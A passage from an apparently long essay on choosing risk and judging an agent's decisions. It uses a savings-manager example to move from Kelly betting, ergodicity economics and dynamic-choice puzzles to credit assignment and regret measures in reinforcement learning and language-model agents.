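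The advantage can also take a very long time to appear. After 100 rounds of the 50/40 bet, someone staking a quarter has only a 62 per cent chance of being ahead of someone staking an eighth. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,500 rounds. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a study of how soon the growth rule pulls ahead, similarly concludes that the long run can be "quite long" when risks are high, though a moderate number of plays may be enough when risks are low.

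Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule while accepting that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He reports a simulation, run 1,000 times, in which a gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 favourable bets, each returning $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. The gambler staked either the amount set by Kelly's rule or half that amount.

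| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Runs ending above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Worst run | $18 | $145 |

Even after 700 favourable bets, 13 per cent of the full-Kelly runs had made no profit, and one had lost more than 98 per cent. Ziemba recommends smaller stakes and more diversification to clients who want protection against such runs. The advice is sensible, but by giving it Ziemba concedes Samuelson's point that the choice depends on the client.

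Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain why the law of large numbers doesn't settle the dispute. (This Samuelson is Larry, not Paul.) Nearly all long runs contain close to the expected share of good years, but the few that don't can account for most of the expected utility. For the client in the 50/40 bet who values every dollar alike and stakes everything, the runs that contribute most to expected utility have about 71.4 per cent heads. Wealth in those runs grows by 15.4 per cent each round, while their probability shrinks by about 9.1 per cent. Multiplying 1.154 by 0.909 gives 1.05, the factor by which mean wealth grows each round.

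Eden and colleagues prove a general version for clients who, like those in the table, would stake the same fraction of their wealth however much they had. Unusually lucky runs dominate a client's long-run expected utility if she is less cautious than someone with logarithmic utility, and unusually unlucky runs dominate it if she is more cautious. Typical runs determine it only if her utility is logarithmic. Eden and colleagues don't say whether people ought to care this much about unlikely events. Some philosophers call it fanatical to let a tiny chance of an enormous reward decide a choice, but a client may have good reason to worry about a small chance of destitution.

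### Ergodicity economics

Peters thinks economists took a wrong turn when they dealt with these bets by introducing utility. A quantity is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its expected value:

lim (as T → ∞) of (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T)/T = E[f].

When an agent stakes everything on each round of the 50/40 bet, expected wealth rises but wealth falls towards zero in nearly every long run, so wealth is not ergodic. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, because it averages about −0.05 per round both over time and over possible tosses.

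Peters proposes that people maximise the growth rate that suits the way their wealth changes. When gains and losses are fixed sums, as with wages, this rate is the change in wealth per unit of time. When they are proportions of wealth, it is the change in the logarithm of wealth per unit of time. The same person would look bold in the first situation and cautious in the second, without any change in personality. In an earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters says that people who may choose any utility function can use one to justify reckless behaviour.

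Peters reaches Kelly's rule by a different argument. Kelly assumed that his gambler wants growth. Peters makes the stronger claim that expected utility theory is mistaken because it averages over copies of a person in parallel universes.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory can guide one person making a single choice and does not require anyone to receive the average. They are right about this, because the theory's axioms concern preferences between gambles. The tuition client could rank her gambles without imagining that she would ever receive 60 or 80 units of utility.

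They also give an example in which maximising the growth rate leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving her with a thousandth of a cent. Process B usually multiplies her wealth by 10, but each round there is a one in 10,000 chance that it multiplies it by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ instead. Under B, her chance of ending with $10 million is over 99.9 per cent. But the average change in the base-10 logarithm of her wealth is −3 a round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth maximiser would choose A.

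The example is extreme, but the same thing can happen in any short run with a small risk of near-total loss. Doctor and colleagues also object that people care about more than their final balance. They want money to spend along the way, particularly when raising children, and one growth rate can't describe that. John Kay, who examined ergodicity economics with Matthew Ford, likewise concludes that growth-optimal approaches can't be complete theories of decision-making.

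### Do people adjust to the kind of bet?

Peters's theory predicts that someone who maximises growth will take more risks with fixed sums than with proportions of wealth. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* by putting the same people in both situations. As Peters describes the design, participants started each part with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of coin tosses. In one part, they might choose between a toss that won $40 or lost $30 and one that won $30 or lost $20. In the other, they might choose between a toss that doubled their wealth or cut it by 70 per cent and one that raised it by 30 per cent or cut it by 20 per cent. In this second pair, maximising the average and maximising growth lead to different choices. The first toss has the higher average return, at 15 per cent against 5, but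 repeating it shrinks wealth by about 23 per cent a round, whereas repeating the other grows it by about 2 per cent.

The participants were more cautious when the stakes were proportions of their wealth than when they were fixed amounts. In the version published in 2021, Meder and colleagues report that the participants' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when the stakes were proportional and roughly linear utility when they were fixed, as the growth theory predicts.

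Doctor and colleagues criticised a preliminary version of the study. The experimenters based the payment on only ten of the 312 rounds, picked at random, and replaced sequences that ended below zero or above about $560. According to the critics, Meder and colleagues nevertheless analysed each choice as if participants would receive its result immediately. Proportional gambles are also harder to work out, and people tend to avoid risks they can't calculate. Either problem could make participants appear to have switched utility functions.

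The results are therefore decent evidence that people react to the kind of bet, but weaker evidence about why. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) points out that a growth maximiser can be treated as an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function matches the way wealth changes, so it examines whether an experiment could identify a growth maximiser in a reasonable time, using gambles that range from fixed sums to proportions of wealth. Even a clear result would not establish how much risk a savings client should want.

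### Aims that differ between one run and many

Reinforcement learning has a related problem that doesn't depend on compounding. When the score is a sum of rewards, the policy with the highest expected score for one run also has the highest average over infinitely many. Mirco Mutti and colleagues show in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this may not hold in convex reinforcement learning, where the aim can depend in a more complicated way on how often the agent visits each state. Examples of such aims are exploring all states evenly and imitating an expert's pattern of behaviour.

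Suppose a client wants to hold shares for a third of a two-year run, and the manager can switch only once a year. One policy holds shares for both years with probability one third, and bonds for both years otherwise. Averaged over infinitely many runs, it holds shares a third of the time, so it looks perfect. But each client holds shares for either all or none of her run, and misses the target by 4/9 on average. Another policy always holds shares for one year and bonds for the other. Its average of one half looks worse over many runs, but every client misses her target by only 1/6, the smallest miss possible in a single run.

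Mutti and colleagues prove that choosing a policy by the infinite-run score can cause a large loss when the agent has only a few runs. The possible loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. They also show that the best policy for one run may require remembering what has already happened in it. In this example, a fixed plan of shares in the first year and bonds in the second is enough. But if the manager tossed a coin to choose the first year's fund, he would have to remember the result to switch funds in the second.

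### What the savings manager should use

Maximising expected value is reasonable when any loss would be small compared with the client's wealth and she won't reinvest the results, as with Kelly's gambler, who bets one dollar a week. It also suits a charity that spreads its money over many independent projects and values each dollar of benefit equally. Ten years of a client's savings usually fit neither case.

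As in the first section, bonds pay 3 per cent, and shares have a 60 per cent chance of gaining 20 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of losing 15 per cent. The next table gives the results for $10,000 after ten years. The mixed account returns to half bonds and half shares at the start of each year.

| | Bonds | Half bonds, half shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $13,439 | $15,530 | $17,908 |
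| Median | $13,439 | $15,002 | $15,587 |
| Chance of ending below $10,000 | 0% | 5.5% | 16.6% |

Kelly's rule picks the mix that grows fastest, which here has about 101 per cent in shares and would mean borrowing slightly at the bond rate. That would suit a client who has no bills to pay from the account, leaves her gains in it for decades and cares about proportional changes in her wealth. The manager should still show her the last row of the table, because the term "growth-optimal" may make the mix sound safer than it is.

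A client who needs the money on a certain date may prefer to limit the chance of loss. If she accepts at most a 6 per cent chance of ending below $10,000, the half-and-half account qualifies and the share account doesn't. Compared with shares, the half-and-half account lowers the median by $585 but cuts the chance of a loss by two thirds. But such a limit can violate Independence and Continuity, as described earlier, and it ignores how far below $10,000 she might fall. If she can say how much worse $7,000 would be than $9,000, expected utility can take that into account. Otherwise, a limit is easier for her to understand and for the manager to follow. She may also need a limit on the largest loss and, if she might have to withdraw early, another on losses along the way.

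## Judging each step or the whole plan

A savings client usually approves or rejects her manager's proposals one at a time, rather than ten years of decisions at once. Even if she is right to approve every step, she may not be right to approve of where the steps lead. Suppose each proposal offers a small gain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin. She might sensibly accept one such offer, or ten. After 62 of them, her chance of ruin has passed 6 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 63 per cent.

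### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised the best-known example. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Once a week he may compare all the settings. He must then go back to the one he was on and either stay there or move up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

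Every week he prefers to move up a setting, because he will feel no worse and will be $10,000 richer. By setting 1,000 he has $10 million but is in so much pain that, in White's (2017) telling, he would give back all the money to have the device turned off. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences are circular, which violates Transitivity.

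Quinn thought most people are in a similar position, for example when they keep eating one more bite. A client who takes $20 out of her pension for a treat won't notice the difference when she retires. If she does it every week for 40 years, she takes out $41,600 and also loses the growth on that money.

One reply is that the small steps do add to the pain. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the man first tries the settings many times and describes how each feels. Since the lowest and highest settings feel very different, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. That is evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average, so at some point the expected pain outweighs another $10,000 and he should stop.

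Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this doesn't help when each step carries an independent risk. Suppose every cigarette brings the same pleasure and the same tiny chance of starting a cancer. Because the choices are identical, under standard decision theory a smoker with stable preferences must either accept every cigarette or refuse them all. But someone who smokes a few and then quits seems rational.

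They also describe Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. Surely he may accept, even if his pain is already at the level where a self-torturer ought to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a good theory must let a person accept any one of these offers in isolation but require him to stop somewhere in a long series of them. Standard theory can't do both, because it treats an offer the same way whether it comes alone or in a series. A defender of standard theory could answer that Barry is making the self-torturer's mistake, and that it looks harmless because he makes it only once.

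Duncan MacIntosh accepts that the preferences are circular and concludes that a man who really has them should go to 1,000, because stopping at any earlier setting means turning down something he prefers. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the man also has a view of the series as a whole. If he could pick any one of the 1,001 settings, he would never pick the last.

Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look better when he gets there. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he doesn't need a plan, because avoiding agony is a vague project, like writing a book. No single hour of work is essential to the book, but the writer has to put in enough hours. Likewise, the self-torturer has to turn down the money at some point before it is too late. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that each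 step up satisfies the man's preferences better, but argues that it can still fail another condition an action must meet before he ought to do it.

According to all these replies except MacIntosh's, the man must stop somewhere, but they differ on whether a fault in a single step explains why. Without settling that dispute, the pension client can set herself a yearly limit on withdrawals, which makes her consider the total.

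### A preference that reverses

The self-torturer's preferences never change, but a client can approve a plan and later reject one of its steps because a payment is closer, even if nobody has influenced her. Suppose she values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days), and she can have either $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 12.

| Day on which she is asked | Value of $50 on day 10 | Value of $100 on day 12 | Choice |
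|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 | $100 |
| 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/4 = 25 | Either |
| 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/3 = 33.3 | $50 |

This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting. With a constant discount factor γ, the $100 is worth 2γ² times as much as the $50 on every day before the first payment, so the client's preference can't reverse. The example is extreme, since this client would take $50 today over $99 tomorrow, but gentler curves can also cross when the amounts are closer together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), psychological experiments suggest that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way. It gives the example of a woman who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers one more small indulgence first.

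The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in 1955. Later writers, including the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen, distinguished three ways of dealing with them.

A naive chooser makes the plan she likes best today and assumes she will follow it. On day 0 she plans to wait for the $100, but on day 10 she takes the $50.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. She knows she will take the $50 if she is free to, so on day 0 she looks for a way to prevent this. If the manager offers to lock the money away until day 12, she would pay him up to about $3.15 on day 0, which is the difference between the two values in the first row. She would even prefer a locked payment of $60 on day 12, worth 4.6 to her on day 0, to a free choice between the $50 and the $100. If she can't lock the money away, she takes the $50 as the naive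 chooser does, but she expected to.

A resolute chooser decides on day 0 to wait, and on day 10 she waits because that was her plan. She gets the full $100 without paying for a lock.

Sophistication can also make someone give up a harmless pleasure. Suppose a client wants to buy one lottery ticket but knows that after buying it she will want a second, which she now thinks would be a waste. If she expects to give in, she buys none, even though she always prefers one ticket to none.

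### Whether a plan can bind the person who made it

On one view, a rational person should judge each choice by what she can still bring about. On day 10, the client can affect only which payment she gets. If she prefers the $50, it is hard to see why a decision she made ten days ago should stop her from taking it. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, explains that in decision theory this implies a person is a series of temporary agents with different incentives. The present agent can control later ones only by changing their incentives or options, as a workplace pension does when it requires a month's notice and charges a penalty for withdrawals.

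McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that being rational means following the way of deliberating that serves a person best overall. The resolute chooser ends up with more money than the sophisticated one who pays for a lock, so her way of choosing seems better by the standards of both. But the same argument supports some strange actions. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She would be paid before it was time to drink, and she wouldn't have to drink to keep the money. Someone who judges each choice separately knows that she will then have no reason to drink, so she can't sincerely intend to and doesn't get the money. Gauthier and McClennen say that the rational person forms the intention, collects the money and drinks. According to the Stanford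 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop, but not that anyone should drink the toxin.

Michael Bratman takes a more moderate position. He thinks there is rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that a planner should generally avoid changes she will regret when the plan is over. On day 12 a client who took the $50 would probably regret it, so she should wait. Nobody would regret leaving the toxin in the glass, so Bratman's test gives no reason to drink it.

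Keeping to a plan also helps when a client can't rank her options. An earlier section described a client who finds leaving her savings to her daughter incomparable with leaving them to a hospice. Suppose she pays a lawyer $2,000 to set up a trust for the hospice, then cancels it in favour of her daughter. Neither decision is wrong by itself, but her daughter now gets $2,000 less than if she had been chosen at the start. The example adapts one by the philosopher John Broome, in which Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and turns back at the foot of the mountain, having already damaged Isaac's trust in him.

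Bratman's view seems the most useful for judging a manager, because it lets the client hold him to a plan without forbidding either of them to change it. If she calls on day 10 to demand the $50, he can ask what has changed, as Schrage's charter requires for important decisions. A new bill would be a reason to change the plan, but the fact that the money is closer would not.

### Giving each step its share of the result

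Even a client who judges only the whole plan will want to know which steps to change. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem and usually approach it by comparing each action with what the agent would normally have done.

Let V(s) be the total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a given policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total if it takes action a in that state and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the action is

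A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002 connects these single-step scores with the value of a whole policy. Without discounting, it is

V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E_new[A_old(s₀, a₀) + A_old(s₁, a₁) + …].

The left side is how much better the new policy is from the starting state s₀. The right side adds up the advantages of the new policy's actions, measured against the old policy and averaged over the runs that the new policy produces. It works because an action's advantage is, on average, its reward plus the old value of the next state minus the old value of the present one. When we add these up over a run, the values in the middle cancel, leaving the total reward minus the old value of the starting state. (With discounting, the advantage at step t has weight γᵗ.)

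Suppose the client wants $11,000 after three years, and the reward is 1 if she gets it and 0 otherwise. The funds have the same returns and odds as before. The old policy always buys bonds, which turn $10,000 into $10,927, so it never succeeds from the starting balance. The new policy buys shares first, switches to bonds after a rise and stays in shares after a fall until the balance passes the target.

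| Point in the new plan | Chance of reaching it | Purchase | Advantage over the old policy | Chance × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, $10,000 | 100% | Shares | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After a rise, $12,000 | 60% | Bonds for two years | 0 | 0 |
| After a fall, $8,500 | 40% | Shares | 0 | 0 |
| After a fall and a rise, $10,200 | 24% | Shares | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| After two falls, $7,225 | 16% | Shares | 0 | 0 |

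The last column adds up to 0.744, the new policy's chance of success. We can check this directly, because the client succeeds if the market rises in the first year (0.6) or falls once and then rises twice (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144).

Measured against the old policy, the second-year purchase after a fall has an advantage of zero, because even a rise to $10,200 is useless if the manager then returns to bonds. But if he removes this purchase from the new plan, the client can no longer recover from a bad first year, and her chance of success drops to 0.6. Measured against the new policy, buying bonds at that point has an advantage of −0.36. The value of the purchase depends on what the manager does next, so he can't use advantages to decide which steps to drop unless he also specifies what he will do afterwards.

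### Why the values are hard to find

We could fill in the table only because we knew the odds. In practice, someone has to estimate the old policy's value in every state that the new policy reaches. A manager who has only ever bought bonds has never seen the client's balance fall to $8,500, so he can't use his records to work out what usually happens from there.

If an agent works in a simulation or on a computer that can save its state, researchers can return to the same point, try another action and compare the results. They can't do this with last year's stock market, because they can't restore it. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, researchers have to restore everything that affects the outcome, including whatever the agent can't see, and let both attempts continue under the same rules. The average difference in results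 then measures the effect of the action under those rules.

Without such reruns, a record may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to savings. A manager gets a private tip in half of all years, which his records don't mention. He buys shares when he gets a tip and bonds when he doesn't, and his client meets her target every year. Two different situations could produce these same records. In the first, shares would have met the target every year, but bonds would have failed in the years with tips. In the second, bonds would have met the target every year, but shares would have failed in the years without tips. Shares are therefore better on average in the first situation and worse in the second.

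Knowing the result can make the judgement worse. Some methods credit each step with the change in the predicted chance of success. Under the new policy, the client starts with a chance of 0.744. If the market rises in the first year, her chance goes up to 1, so the share purchase gets a credit of 0.256. If the market falls, her chance drops to 0.36, and the same purchase gets a credit of −0.384. Over many runs these credits average zero, which is correct for an action the policy already prescribes, but in a single run they reflect only whether the market rose or fell.

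Zhang adds that when an action looks bad afterwards, the agent may have made an error, lacked information it had no way to get, or been right to try something in order to learn from it. Most current methods don't distinguish between these cases. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined closely, 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, but only 10 address the possibility that the agent or its record may miss part of the situation.

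### Crediting the steps of language-model agents

The problem is worse for language models that carry out long tasks, because training often gives them one score at the end. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, runs averaged about 64 turns, where a turn is one response from the model plus whatever its tools returned. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs the same task several times and gives every step in a run that run's score minus the group's average. If three runs out of four succeed, every step in the successful runs gets +0.25 and every step in the failed run gets −0.75, even if all four began with the same action. Researchers who trained agents this way found that some fell into an "echo trap", repeating the same safe actions.

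Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, 56 of which propose ways of assigning credit. VinePPO, which was designed for written reasoning, stops partway through a solution, has the model finish it several times and uses the average score as the value at that point. This takes a lot of resources when each attempt involves websites or other software, so AgentPRM trains a second model to predict the value of each step. AgentPRM reports that this needed about an eighth as much data as repeated attempts.

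In a method called C3, a language model predicts how the run would have gone if one step had been different. This takes little compute, but Zhang points out that the prediction may be wrong and needs checking against real reruns. CARL updates the agent only on the steps where its choice of action was most uncertain. In its developers' tests, CARL matched the results of full training with 72 per cent fewer updates, but an uncertain choice may hardly affect the outcome. Zhang doesn't rank the methods, because their developers tested them with different models, tasks and budgets.

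### Testing choices where runs diverge

Another way to judge a step is to find two attempts at the same task that both went well until one choice separated them. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from such points, which they call decision forks. They use "taste" to mean the ability to make good decisions whose results appear much later. The model sees the task, the work so far and two possible next steps, but not what happened afterwards. It has to pick the step that led to the better result.

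Their questions come from 2,677 attempts at software tasks and 1,132 runs on AI research tasks. Some forks come from pairs of attempts, one successful and one not. Others come from a single run in which an agent failed with one approach and recovered with another. A language model proposed 4,657 forks and rejected most of them. Pan and colleagues then removed any question that four other models could all answer from the wording of the options alone. They also removed any question where at least one of the four disagreed with the answer after seeing the whole record. This left 502 questions, 390 of them about software.

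Each model answered every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. Pan and colleagues also had a model judge how far ahead someone would need to look before the right answer became clear.

| When the right answer becomes clear | Questions | Average score of the 14 models |
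|---|---|---|
| From a decisive fact already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| From weighing the hints already visible | 219 | 42.9% |
| After the next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| After a completed check or more work | 69 | 21.0% |

More thinking didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2, both within the margin of error. The scores also correlate only loosely with success on whole software tasks (0.63 across 11 models).

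The fall in the last column may not reflect poor judgement by the models. If the deciding evidence appears only after the choice, a model that picks the losing option may have chosen sensibly on what it knew. Pan and colleagues define the better option as the one with the higher expected result, but they label it by what happened in the recorded runs. A test built this way from the tuition example, with one run for each fund, would mark shares as the right answer whenever the market rose, even though bonds were the better decision. Pan and colleagues told their question-writing model to reject forks where luck explained the difference, which should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

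The way the questions were selected also makes the test harder than ordinary work. In about two thirds of them, the wrong option is one that a capable agent actually tried first, so it probably looked attractive. This may be why the average in the last row is below 25 per cent. A model that picked an option at random and kept to it in both orders would score about 50 per cent, so a score this low suggests that models often chose the option that later failed, whichever order the options came in.

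Two human reviewers checked a sample of 100 questions, including some that the filters had removed. A reviewer who thought one option was clearly better agreed with the label in 170 of 172 cases. But the reviewers had already read what happened, so this doesn't show that anyone could have picked the better option beforehand. Which option counts as better can also depend on a narrow test. In one software question, the winning attempt copied just the five required fields. The losing one passed on the whole block of data that contained them, and failed because a hidden test rejected the extra fields.

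Pan and colleagues also trained a smaller model to make these choices. They showed one copy the right answers and taught a second copy, which didn't see them, to imitate the first copy's reasoning. The second copy's score on software tasks it had not trained on rose from 30.0 to 47.9 per cent. Its advice then raised another agent's success rate on 41 tasks from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent when all the advice was correct. This is good evidence that better choices at single steps can improve whole runs. However, the advice was about choices that Pan and colleagues had already found to matter in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, and an agent starting a new task doesn't know in advance which choices will matter.

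## Choosing a standard when the best behaviour is unknown or others respond

A client needs a standard to compare her manager with, whether she judges single steps or a whole plan. If she knew all the odds, she could work out the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total, and measure how far her manager fell short of it. In practice she rarely knows the odds, and a manager who has to learn them can't act perfectly from the first day. If other people respond to what he does, she can't tell from his record what a different policy would have earned.

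### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind one, it receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, starting at once. Behind the other, it always receives 0. Nothing shows which door is which, and the agent can never come back. This example comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it to show the limits of regret as a standard. The thesis defines regret over m steps as

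R = max E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ | π′] − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ | π],

where π is the agent's policy and the maximum is over all policies π′, including the one that happens to pick the right door.

| | Regret if the left door is good | Regret if the right door is good |
|---|---|---|
| Choose left | 0 | m |
| Choose right | m | 0 |
| Toss a coin | m/2 | m/2 |

Each row adds up to m, as would the row for any other way of choosing, so no agent can do well in both worlds. Two agents that reason identically can end up 1,000 points apart after 1,000 steps, so a judge who scores them by their distance from the optimum penalises one of them for bad luck.

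The problem would almost disappear if the agent could start again. It could try the left door in its first run and, if it got nothing, choose the right door in every later run. Over 100 runs of 1,000 steps, it would lose at most 1,000 points out of 100,000. Researchers usually test learning agents on tasks that restart like this, but a client whose agent loses her savings can't start again.

*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) tested simulated robots that had to learn without restarts. One was a hopping robot that earned more reward the closer it came to a target speed, which sometimes changed without warning. When it used TD3, a common learning method, the robot fell over trying to match the new speed and then made little progress, because it could not easily practise hopping from the ground. Its average reward per step was 0.23 when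 the target stayed the same and −2.42 when it changed. A method that planned ahead at every step averaged 0.51 and 0.57 in the same two conditions. A robot's total lifetime reward therefore depends much more on whether it falls early than on how well it otherwise hops.

### Asking for less than the optimum

The thesis also examines weaker standards, such as Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. When the possible worlds include everything a computer could simulate, every agent meets this standard, because for any policy there is some world where it does better than the alternatives.

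An agent is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the best average result over the possible worlds, weighted by their probabilities. This standard handles the two doors sensibly, since either choice is fine if both arrangements are equally likely. But which behaviour counts as optimal depends on the probabilities. The thesis constructs an agent that begins almost certain that any departure from its routine leads to a reward of 0 for ever. For that agent, nearly any routine that earns some reward is Bayes-optimal.

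A judge could also compare the agent only with programs that could run on the same computer, a standard called bounded optimality, but all those programs would face the same two doors.

The thesis concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only one of its standards that is both objective and demanding enough to be useful. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the reward it can expect from its present position gets ever closer to the most that any policy could expect from there. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) notes that an agent can meet this standard even after entering a place it can never leave. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step. It counts as optimal because it receives 0 reward from then on and no policy could do better from that position.

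This objection is much weaker if the agent can recover from its mistakes. The thesis proves that if the agent loses little enough value in recovering as time passes, and discounts in a suitable way, an asymptotically optimal agent's average regret per step shrinks to zero. A manager who picks a poor fund can switch next year, so a client can reasonably compare him with the best fund over a long period. But if he hands all her money to a fraudster, his later skill can't recover it.

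### Judging an agent from where it stands

External regret is a more practical measure. It compares what the agent earned with what the best single action would have earned at every step, leaving the rest of the record as it was. If uₜ is the reward at step t, which may depend on earlier actions as well as the current one, then

external regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

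Suppose a manager receives a fresh $10,000 each year for four years. Shares gain 20 per cent in the first, third and fourth years and lose 15 per cent in the second, while bonds always gain 3 per cent. The manager buys bonds, shares, bonds and shares, and makes $1,100. Buying shares every year would have made $4,500, so his external regret is $3,400. Someone who foresaw every movement would have made $6,300, but external regret compares the manager only with the best single choice repeated every year.

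An agent can keep external regret low without knowing anything about how rewards arise. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a bound for EXP3, a method that uses only the rewards from the actions it takes. If there are k actions and each reward lies between 0 and 1, its regret after T rounds is at most √(7Tk ln k). With two actions, that is about 31 after 100 rounds and 312 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 31 per cent of the maximum reward to 3 per cent.

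Choosing the wrong door gives an external regret of just 1, however long the run lasts. Changing only the agent's current action would have gained 1 point at the first step and nothing afterwards.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to agents that never stop learning. They treat each history the agent reaches as a new world and ask how well the agent suits the worlds it actually finds itself in. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "always follow this fixed policy instead". At each step, the judge works out how much reward the agent could expect over the next stretch if it made the change, and subtracts what it could expect without the change. The deviation regret is the average of these differences:

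ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σ (E[Gₜ | hₜ, with φ] − E[Gₜ | hₜ, without φ]).

The sum runs over steps 1 to T, hₜ is the history the agent has reached by step t, and Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴴrₜ₊ₕ is the discounted reward from that step to H steps later. If ρ(φ) approaches zero for every deviation φ in a chosen set, the agent is hindsight rational with respect to that set.

At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that chose the wrong door could have gained about 10 by choosing the other one at the first step. From the second step on, no change to its policy would gain anything. Its deviation regret after T steps is therefore about 10/T. After 1,000 steps this is 0.01, although the agent is 1,000 points short of the optimum.

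That seems fair when the agent had no clue. But the sum would be the same if the agent had ignored a sign on the door. The effect of any single mistake on the average shrinks over time, however careless or damaging the mistake was. A client who uses this standard should therefore assess irreversible decisions separately, by their expected utility when the agent made them.

One objection is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy answer that if the agent sometimes chooses at random, a judge can estimate this by giving more weight to the occasions when the agent happened to act as the deviation would have. They concede a second objection, that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Suppose an agent behind the good door still has to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.8 at each step, and always takes 0.8. Its deviation regret stays at about 2 forever, while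 that of an agent behind the bad door falls to zero, yet nobody would prefer the second agent. Bowling and Elelimy say the measure is best for checking whether an agent is adapting well, and that public rankings may still have to use total reward.

### When others respond

A different problem arises when the agent's actions change what other people do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

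Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The table compares an agent that always defects with one that always cooperates.

| | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat's moves | Cooperates once, then defects 99 times | Cooperates 100 times |
| Points earned | 5 + 99 × 1 = 104 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
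| Best single action against those same moves | Defect, for 104 | Defect, for 500 |
| External regret | 0 | 200 |
| Policy regret | 196 | 0 |

Judged by external regret, the constant defector played perfectly and the cooperator made a serious mistake, even though the cooperator earned almost three times as much. Defecting throughout would not have earned the cooperator 500, because tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. Arora and colleagues observe that an agent can achieve low external regret by making the alternatives look bad. The constant defector does this by provoking its opponent into defecting, and cooperating against those defections would have earned nothing.

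They propose policy regret instead, which asks what the agent would have earned if it had taken the best single action from the start and everyone had responded to that:

policy regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

This formula differs from the one for external regret only in that the action a replaces the earlier actions too. Constant cooperation would have earned 300, so the defector's policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196. The comparison is only with repeating a single action, so policy regret can be negative. An agent that cooperated 99 times and defected in the last round would earn 302, giving it a policy regret of −2.

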